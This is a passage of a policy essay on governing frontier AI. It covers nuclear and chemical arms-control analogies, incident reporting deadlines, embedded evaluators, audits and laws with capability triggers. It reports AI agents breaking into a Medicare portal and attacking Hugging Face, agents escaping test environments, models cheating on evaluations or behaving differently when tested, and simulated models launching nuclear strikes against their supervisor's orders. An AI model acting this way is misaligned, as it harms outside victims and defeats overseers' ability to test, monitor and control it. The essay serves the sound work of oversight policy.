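Fujimoto and Benz also contrast AI's rapid advances with those of nuclear weapons, which they say evolved over decades. Governments may agree on a limit for AI only after the systems it covers have fallen out of use. Their comparison draws on an essay by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison.

The contrast is weaker for the early nuclear age. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, released the equivalent of 10.4 million tonnes. That is almost a 700-fold increase in a little over seven years, or a doubling about every nine months. Governments have therefore faced very rapid change in a dangerous technology before. AI's time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, but explosive power and task length measure very different things, so these rates don't show that AI is advancing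 twice as fast in any general sense.

Governments didn't always keep up with missile technology. American and Soviet officials negotiated over long-range missiles from 1969 to 1972. In 1970, during the talks, the United States began to deploy missiles that each carried several warheads. The 1972 agreement limited launchers but not warheads, so both countries could legally keep adding warheads.

Fast growth in the explosive power of nuclear weapons soon stopped mattering much, because a larger bomb adds little once one bomb can destroy a city. Nobody has identified a point where improvements in AI would similarly stop mattering much. Each better bomb also required new hardware, while a software update can change an AI model that millions of people already use. The speed of AI development is therefore a real difference, but one of degree. It matters most when a rule depends on what current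 models can do.

### Private ownership and public money

The US government paid for about two-thirds of the country's research and development in 1964 and less than a fifth in 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures. Companies now pay for about three-quarters. The federal share fell because company spending grew much faster than federal spending. The government still funds about two-fifths of basic research, much of which companies later build on.

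A government that pays for research can choose its direction, own the results and keep them secret. The US government had all three powers over the atomic bomb but has none of them over most frontier AI work. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali (2025) credits American technological dominance partly to federal research money. He also worries about concentration among the companies that have taken over from the government, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two-thirds of the cloud computing market.

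The state still has some control, however. In June 2026, the US government took three days to restrict two of Anthropic's models, without owning any part of the company. But it lacks a say in what the companies build next and routine knowledge of their unreleased systems, such as the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

China has this problem too. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined 2,857 notices of AI contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, close to three-quarters reported no state ownership. Ownership is a weaker guide to control in China, where the Communist Party can put pressure on private firms in many ways. But Defense One (2025) reports that the spread of small suppliers makes it harder for the United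 States to track which weapons China is developing, or to stop American investors from helping.

### The cost of restraint

Bowne calls AI the "quintessential dual-use technology" because it has uses in nearly every civilian and military field. Many earlier technologies were dual-use too, but governments could more easily separate their uses. A power station usually needs uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. Nobody can similarly separate the civilian and military uses of an AI model that finds software flaws.

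Suppose a new generation of models is worth $100 billion to a country's economy and $20 billion to its armed forces, and that it will cause $50 billion of expected harm, all of it from military use. If the country could give up only the military use, it would lose $20 billion, avoid $50 billion of harm and come out $30 billion ahead. If it had to give up the models altogether, it would lose $120 billion to avoid the same harm and end up $70 billion worse off, so it would refuse to give them up even if every rival promised to do the same.

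Chemical weapons show that dual-use technologies can be controlled. Chlorine, for example, can be used as a poison gas or to disinfect drinking water. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for hostile purposes and sends inspectors into civilian factories. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But most armies had found gas disappointing, so they gave up little of military value, and their countries' chemical industries could keep operating.

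In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on all of them. The list is useful, but the result is a little too uniform. For example, he treats verification of AI as impossible, although the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. His main empirical test is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. Countries already at war have unusually strong reasons to reject limits, so this is weak evidence of what governments could agree to in peacetime.

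Governments can also accept limits on how AI is used much more easily than limits on what it can do. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't binding, but neither country had to give up a commercial product to make it. The claim that dual use makes restraint difficult is therefore strong for limits on what models can do, but much weaker for limits on what armed forces may do with them.

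### When rivals treat company progress as state power

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London-based subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites AlphaGo as evidence that rivals may see close links between American companies and the US government even where few exist. It relies on a doctoral study which found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power.

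That study, in Xiao's *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications. Xiao applied the synthetic control method, which combines other cases into an artificial comparison that followed the same trend before an event, then measures how far the real case departs from it afterwards. The number of military papers on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo. Xiao also read the texts and concluded that their authors had used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American strength in AI.

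*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* only partly supports this. It examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, and the most cited of them explains how AlphaGo works and what armies might do with it. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, warned elsewhere that with intelligent weapons, "Once we can't catch up, we may never catch up." But Chinese strategists had also studied the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy, announced in late 2014, which they understood as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. The White House published two reports on AI in 2016, and many Chinese authors read them as a sign that AI had become a national strategy.

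The US government was therefore sending its own signals around the same time. Xiao's method can account for the Third Offset strategy if the strategy had already changed the trend before 2016, but AlphaGo's effect would be hard to separate from the effect of reports published a few months later. Papers are also limited evidence of which weapons were built. People who write about military AI tend to be enthusiasts for it, and *The US Factor* found that few of them urged caution. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese military researchers treated a company's success as information about a rival state, but much weaker evidence that this changed what China's armed forces built.

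A belief like this can still feed an arms race that no government planned. An American company releases a better model only to win customers. Chinese officers can't see its contracts, so they assume the worst and ask for more money for military AI. American officials see the new Chinese programmes and tell their own forces to move faster, which the Chinese officers take as confirmation of their fears. American analysts make the same inference about Chinese companies. *Red Lines* asserts that the Chinese Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector", and treats Chinese companies' models as instruments of the state.

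Governments can make rivals' assumptions about military access to private AI more accurate. Under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, a Chinese planner would now be mostly right to assume that the US military will soon have whatever an American developer releases. Policies meant to help armed forces adopt AI faster therefore also weaken any reassurance that rivals might take from private ownership of the technology.

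Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, disputes that there is an arms race. He told Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1% of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real competition is over who adopts it best. But the budget is an incomplete measure because private investors have already paid for the models the Pentagon uses. If rivals count company progress as military progress, they may respond to spending that doesn't appear in any defence budget.

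### From these conditions to actual harm

The evidence that these conditions lead to harm is uneven.

| Danger | How it could arise | Evidence | Still argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents from haste | Fast change and rivalry lead people to cut testing | Agents reached outside systems during tests in 2026, and the Pentagon cut its central testing office | That haste or rivalry caused those incidents |
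| Escalation between states | Rivals react to company progress, or leaders rely on models in a crisis | Chinese military papers increased after AlphaGo, and models escalated in simulations | That any government would attack to stop a rival's AI |
| Misuse by small groups | Companies sell or publish capable models worldwide | AI companies report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | That AI lets a small group cause mass casualties |
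| Concentration of power | A few people control systems that can replace many workers | A few companies dominate cloud computing | That a company or government could turn this into lasting political control |

*The US Factor* describes how haste could spread. A country shortens its tests to field a weapon first, nothing goes wrong for a while, and others copy it. Everyone then takes more risk, and the original country loses its lead. This is plausible, but a government that has just seen a serious accident may slow down. RAND (2026) warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, and that countries should judge AI by the benefits left after accounting for the damage. By that measure, a country that adopts AI faster isn't necessarily ahead.

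Patell and Guest examine an extreme case of escalation between states, in which a rival fears that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage from AI. They suppose that US leaders have promised restraint, but there is a chance *p* that those leaders or their successors will break the promise. If the rival would lose *c* by fighting a war to prevent the advantage, and *V* by becoming a victim of it, the rival holds back only if *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. For example, if *c* is 10 and *V* is 100, the rival tolerates a chance of up to 10%.

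To extend the model to private ownership, let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the US government could get hold of the company's system. The rival then compares *p* × *q* with *c*/*V*. If it puts *p* at 20%, it holds back as long as it thinks *q* is no more than 50%, and attacks if it treats the company and the state as one, which makes *q* 100%. Real leaders don't calculate like this, and Patell and Guest stress that an overwhelming advantage may not be possible. They also note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a war is. A more ordinary response to the same fear would be to develop and deploy AI recklessly to keep up.

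The models could also make a crisis worse. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five tended to escalate at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a similar study in 2025, models sometimes launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced all these models, and a model playing a president doesn't have to deal with the people who would surround a real president. The experiments are a good reason to test models before officers rely on them in a crisis, though they don't predict what officers would do.

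Private ownership probably contributes most to misuse by small groups, because companies want as many customers as possible. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet it struggled to make good sarin, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Reliable help from a model could matter a lot to such a group. But the group would still need materials, equipment and practice, so a chatbot's correct answers in a test don't show how much more damage the group could do with its help. The evidence is stronger for hacking, where Bengio and colleagues report real cases, though much of that evidence comes from AI companies' own analyses.

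Power can become concentrated in either companies or government. Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, argues that companies use talk of an arms race to win government favours and avoid scrutiny. Moving frontier AI into government hands would reduce that danger but increase the danger that a government uses AI to watch or coerce its people. Governments have always needed many officials to cooperate in this, and some refuse. AI could do much of those officials' work. The nuclear programme gave the state complete ownership of a weapon that was of little use for governing its own citizens, so it offers no precedent for state ownership of AI.

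### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and they expect many future jobs to centre on controlling it.

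*AI as Normal Technology* separates the speed of invention from the speed of use. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Customers then try the products, and organisations eventually change how they work to get the full benefit. In slides on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades, because the later steps depend on people and institutions. If he is right, a doubling time of four months describes only the first step, and society has much longer to adapt than that rate suggests.

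Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this. US firms have adopted AI slowly, agents still failed at most of the longer tasks OpenAI's researchers gave them, and Pentagon staff used GenAI.mil mainly for memos and slides. Individuals have adopted AI faster than firms have, but using a chatbot each week is only an early step in Narayanan's sequence.

Military use fits the thesis less well, and Narayanan and Kapoor treat it as an exception that needs separate analysis. Sullivan's *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) gives three reasons why armed forces adopt AI faster than businesses do: even small advantages are valuable in war, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm from mistakes, and secrecy keeps outsiders from finding those mistakes. Few people can sue an army over a bad classified system, whereas a hospital that buys a bad system may face a lawsuit.

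Sullivan's most striking example is Israel, whose AI tools reportedly raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Outsiders don't know how accurate the tools were, but Sullivan points out that the increase matters even if every target was lawful. The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage separately for each strike. Ten times as many lawful targets can therefore mean roughly ten times as many civilian deaths, without any single strike breaking the law. However, Sullivan overstates the pace when he describes military AI as being in a full sprint. His examples are mostly software and wartime experiments, whereas the Pentagon's autonomous drones are years behind schedule.

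Misuse is another difficulty, because a hacker doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor address it in a May 2026 sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience, meaning better defences throughout society, doesn't fail all at once. The history of encryption supports their point about the chokepoint. The Medicare break-in also partly supports them, because the AI agent exploited a weakness that the agency could have fixed. But the agent found the weakness before the agency did. Resilience depends on institutions acting before an attack, and they are often slow to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may later be forced into harsher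 and less effective measures.

It is also unclear what would prove the thesis wrong. The original essay makes predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say the core of the thesis is their account of cause and effect, not any specific impact, and call it a very weak claim. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that effects can arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with older technologies.

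Normal technologies have not always been well governed either. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not pass the first comprehensive federal law on car safety until 1966, when about 50,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year. The country had almost six decades to adapt to the car, and for most of that time it left safety largely to drivers and manufacturers.

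## How could governments learn of new AI risks and act on them sooner?

The US car-safety law of 1966 gave the federal government staff to study crashes and set standards for new cars. Governments are now building similar bodies for AI and adding reporting duties and audits. These remedies shorten different steps of institutional lag, so a government that invests in the wrong one can spend a lot without acting any sooner.

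| Step | Remedies | What can still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | The developer hasn't detected the incident |
| Understanding | Public testing bodies, evaluators inside companies | Too few testers, or no access to unreleased models |
| Deciding | Rules with triggers, powers delegated to an agency | Disputes about the test behind the trigger |
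| Carrying out | Agreed dates for new safety controls | Companies that write their own standards |
| Enforcing | Audits, fines, shutdown orders | Auditors who depend on the companies they check |

### Public testing bodies

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test frontier models but cannot demand access to a model, block its release or fine its developer. Both depend on agreements with the companies, which have let them test some models before release since 2024. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. MeriTalk reports that the American centre now has "Super Intelligence" in its name because President Trump has told officials to use that term for AI.

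Their findings have changed products. The American centre found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a day. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government testers had discovered a new way around Claude's safeguards, and that it had redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking only that method. In both cases the company changed a model's protections but did not change its decision about releasing the model. Voluntary access works well for finding flaws a developer can fix, because the developer wants to hear about them. It works less well for findings that weigh against a launch, because the developer decides whether to invite the testers back.

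In June 2026, Trump gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. They finished on time, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, but the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework. A company that missed the official briefing might have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

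Testing a finished model shortly before release also comes too late for some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that risk depends partly on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model. Apollo earns money from this kind of evaluation, so it gains if companies accept the argument, but the Medicare break-in, carried out by an unreleased model, also supports the argument.

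### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic began within five weeks. It gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly like that of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so outsiders examine the material and publish their conclusions.

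OpenAI has done less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Each has a defined task. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but argues that they get less than the employee-level access Altman promised. The terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) support his criticism, since they set "scoped rules of access" for a team that will stay for four months.

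In an earlier trial at OpenAI with narrower terms, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found flaws in how the company monitored its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws, but the evaluators did not verify this (CNA, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
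| Time | Three weeks, July–August 2026 | Announced October 2026 | Four months, announced November 2026 |
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Limited by agreed rules |
| Publication | A broad summary, with no right to reveal what OpenAI removed | No prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some kinds of information | Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work |

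Good access doesn't guarantee an informative public report. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, saying that the evidence it removed could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal the redactions, so readers at least know how much of the argument they cannot check. Governments could ask to see the full version in confidence, as bank supervisors see accounts that the public does not.

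The teams are also tiny. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". When Anthropic searched its own records for incidents, it flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people each reading 100 a day would need about 61 working years to read them all.

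Random sampling can miss rare but serious problems. If evaluators find no problems in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the transcripts contain one. But 0.3% of 9.2 million is about 27,600 transcripts, and even one agent in the wrong computer system can matter. Evaluators therefore have to rely on AI models for most of the searching, and their conclusions are only as reliable as those models. Six people can more easily judge whether the company's own monitoring works, which is probably the best use of their time.

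### What a reporting deadline can achieve

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the break-in and OpenAI's email to the Australian government. Assuming that OpenAI discovered the break-in on 12 August, the latest possible date, we can calculate how much of that delay a deadline would have removed.

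| What changes | Days from break-in to notice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 |
| OpenAI must report within 15 days of discovery | 70 |
| OpenAI must report within 72 hours of discovery | 58 |
| OpenAI must report within 48 hours of discovery | 57 |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in in half the time, but waits just as long to report it | About 57 |
| OpenAI discovers the break-in within two days and must report within 72 hours | 5 |

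A duty to report within 72 hours would have shortened the delay by only 26 days, all of them after 12 August, and a 48-hour deadline would have saved one more day. Halving the time OpenAI took to discover the break-in would have helped slightly more than the 72-hour duty, but the two together would still have left a delay of about a month. To bring the delay under a week, OpenAI would have had to discover the break-in within days and report it promptly. If OpenAI actually discovered the break-in before 12 August, a 72-hour duty would have saved more than 26 days.

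A deadline also needs a clear starting point. OpenAI said it delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. If the deadline is counted only from when a developer fully understands an incident, a company can take a month to report it and still comply. The law should instead count from when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident.

Many incidents fall outside existing reporting duties. SB 53 defines critical incidents mainly by death, injury and the risk of catastrophe. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, reports that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold. The Medicare break-in apparently injured nobody, so it probably would not have met the threshold either. Any report would have gone to a Californian agency, which would then have had to tell Australia. OpenAI did notify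 EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with each other.

A panel of experts that advised Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that California cut its reporting deadline to 48 hours and cover more kinds of incident, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Judging by the Medicare case, covering more incidents would matter more than shortening the deadline. The panel also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who could tell officials about an incident that a company has found but not reported.

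### Finding incidents sooner

In October three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and tests. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to give agents only the access they need, route their internet traffic through a monitored gateway and build ways to stop them quickly. Developers should also set up a channel through which outsiders can report an agent's behaviour. (NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency and CISA protects civilian networks.)

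The gateway could also solve a problem the Philadelphia police had with the false murder tip, which looked like any other spam. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its developer. If the gateway attached a verifiable label to everything an agent sent, the receiving website could recognise it at once. The gateway would have to add the label because an agent that ignores its instructions might not label its own messages. The most worrying agents, those that escape the gateway, would still be anonymous.

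Victims could do more of the detecting, since their systems keep records that no agent wrote. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that the federal practices address developers and neglect the organisations that developers' agents break into. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company has an interest in selling protection to such organisations, and he may expect too much of ordinary monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that conventional tools can miss unauthorised actions by agents. Investigators also need the original records, because a model can behave differently the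 second time and they may be unable to reproduce an incident.

The agencies' definition of an incident could cause delay. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions falls outside the definition. The distinction is useful to engineers, who need different fixes for a hijacked agent and one that broke its limits without being told to. But someone whose website an agent has just entered can't tell which kind it was, and the developer may need weeks to find out. A reporting system should therefore accept reports before the incident has been classified.

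### Near misses and candid reports

The federal practices also cover near misses, events that could easily have become incidents. If an agent gets out of its test environment and a second barrier stops it, nobody is harmed, but the escape shows that the first barrier doesn't work. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training and internal use.

Companies have reasons to keep such events quiet. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that a candid report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Other developers could use these details to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use them to prove negligence. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the actions of its agents, citing 80 incidents that he said showed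 a loss of control. Companies may write fewer reports if they see them used as evidence.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes names before sharing the reports. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. GovAI proposes trying similar "safe harbours" for AI developers. Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. That article is weak evidence because it comes from a software company's news page.

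Aviation's incident-reporting system would be hard to copy in AI. A pilot can stay anonymous among thousands, but so few companies train frontier models that a description of an incident will often identify the developer. Protection from penalties would therefore matter more than anonymity. That protection should probably cover near misses and promptly reported incidents, but not harm to outsiders, who would otherwise lose their claim to compensation because the company reported the harm quickly.

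### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They promised to set up safety controls and have insiders and independent outsiders review them, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that company boards are to oversee the process. The Accord is voluntary, although the White House was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

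CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of each board will "aim" to review compliance by the same January date. If the companies keep to this, they will have auditors three months after signing, whereas the EU took more than three years just to adopt its AI Act. But each company writes its own internal standards, so an auditor can confirm full compliance even if the standards are weak.

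The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to turn such promises into a policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times. Its report is due around 12 February 2027, 120 days after it adopted its charter on 15 October. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a study of AI's risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

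The charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. MeriTalk quotes Clayton as telling companies that "if your product does that, you are responsible". The task force appears to have no power of its own to punish a company that does not report these incidents, though Ferguson's agency can demand documents and sue.

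Michael, who has to design the reporting system, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo that justified excluding the company. Anthropic and its competitors will have to send their most embarrassing information to a system designed by an official who also buys from them. An agency with no contracts to award would be a safer recipient, for much the same reason that pilots report to NASA.

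Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would turn out to be a public-relations exercise. A later president could dissolve the task force with a signature. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might also let the industry set up its own regulatory body. American stockbrokers have such a body, which can fine and expel its members, and federal law requires most brokers to join. Without a similar law, an AI developer could avoid discipline by leaving the body.

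### Rules with triggers

Better information shortens only the first steps. A legislature can also shorten the decision by making it in advance. For example, a law could require a developer to limit hacking-related features to customers it has vetted, and to pass a security inspection, if its model completes a simulated attack on a company network in at least three of ten attempts. Legislators would then have the political argument before such a model exists, and officials would only have to run the test when it arrives. If that takes one month instead of the 18 months needed for a new rule, AI will change far less in the meantime.

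Frontier developers already use rules of this kind in their safety policies, but they can rewrite those policies when a trigger becomes inconvenient. A law would be harder to change. But a trigger depends on its test, and developers and evaluators don't always agree on what a test has shown. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A model cheats when it gets a task marked correct without doing the work, for instance by exploiting the scoring program.

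Suppose a law applies to any model that succeeds at 55% or more of 100 tasks. A model solves 50 honestly, cheats on 12 and fails 38. If cheating counts as failure, the model scores 50% and the law doesn't apply. If cheating counts as success, the model scores 62% and the law applies. If the testers discard the 12 tasks, the model scores 50 out of 88, or 57%, and the law still applies. All three methods are defensible, since a model that cheats hasn't shown the skill but may well have it. A developer facing an expensive duty would hire experts to argue that cheating is failure, and a court could take a year to decide which method to use.

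Softer evidence, such as a survey, leads to longer disputes. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from its models' ability to do AI research was low, based partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. The two organisations disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough, though neither was necessarily wrong about the danger itself. A legal trigger would require a yes-or-no decision on whether such evidence was sufficient.

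Tests also go out of date. A law might set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours when the best model is at 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements in May. If time horizons doubled every four months, newer models would reach the trigger in a little over five months. No test could confirm this unless someone had built longer tasks by then. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently could score below any trigger for even longer.

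Lawmakers can limit the harm from inconclusive tests by deciding in advance how the law will treat them. Presuming that the model is dangerous gives its developer a reason to pay for a better test, whereas presuming that it is safe lets the developer benefit from unclear results. However, a presumption of danger will also produce false alarms, possibly many. Suppose a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If two of 20 new models are dangerous, the test will flag on average 1.8 dangerous models and 3.6 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms will be false. An alarm from such a test would justify a closer examination or a short delay, but not a ban.

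### Delegated powers and expiry dates

A legislature can't foresee every test it will need, so it can let an agency update the details. American drug law does this to keep up with new drugs. When chemists slightly alter a banned drug to make a legal one, the government can temporarily ban the new substance without waiting for Congress or the usual scientific review. The ban expires after two years, or three if extended, unless officials complete the full process. An equivalent power for AI would let an agency restrict a newly discovered capability at once, but would require the agency to produce its evidence later.

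In June 2026, the US government restricted two Anthropic models as quickly as a temporary drug ban can be imposed, but without the published evidence that accompanies such a ban. An automatic end date would have forced officials to justify the order or drop it. They later lifted it, but nothing guaranteed that they would. An AI order should also expire much sooner than a drug ban, since two years is six doublings at the recent rate.

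American agencies have less room to improvise than they did before 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would now have to state plainly which powers it is giving an agency, which is hard to do for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

Expiry dates are riskier for whole laws. The federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Where bills stall easily, an expiry date helps a law's opponents. A compulsory review is weaker but safer, because the rules stay in force if legislators ignore it. California's SB 53, for instance, requires a state department to recommend every year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

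### Audits, fines and shutdown orders

Someone still has to check that developers follow the rules. Newsom signed dozens of AI bills in September 2026 and also sped up laws that create a registry of AI auditors and set standards for them. His expert panel wants the state to license the auditors and withdraw the licences of any that lack skill or independence. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that evaluators want to keep working with developers, so they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with them.

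The panel therefore suggests that officials, rather than the company, might choose the auditor. An experiment published by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues in 2013 provides good evidence for this from another industry. Some factories in the Indian state of Gujarat were randomly assigned pollution auditors paid from a central fund, while others kept hiring their own. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. They also faced spot checks, so assignment may not explain the whole effect. AI auditing would be harder to organise this way, because few people can do it and no instrument measures a model's safety as directly as instruments measure smoke.

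The fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are probably too small to persuade a frontier developer to delay a launch for a safety check. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its May 2026 revenue run rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 11 minutes. Still, a fine can hurt a company's reputation, and several violations add up.

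A shutdown order would be far more burdensome. The panel recommends letting state officials order one when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, and requiring large developers to prove in advance that they can switch their models off. Legislators would first have to pass a law. Anthropic's response to the June restrictions showed that a company can turn off a model for every customer when the model runs on servers the company controls. An order to the developer wouldn't stop a model whose weights are already public, or a copy that a thief or an agent has made elsewhere. It also works only if somebody tells officials while the agent is still running.

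## Should AI development be slowed so that institutions can catch up?

Incident reports, audits and laws with triggers are meant to help institutions act faster. Companies and governments could also narrow the gap by slowing AI development. In 2026, some of the people who build frontier models began to ask for a way to do that.

### What the letter and the essay ask for

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reports that the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

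The signatories write that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, which would affect the speed of progress in ways that are hard to predict. They ask the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" this development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). These tools would be used to slow AI down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The request doesn't require anyone to slow down yet, and it doesn't specify how long a slowdown would last.

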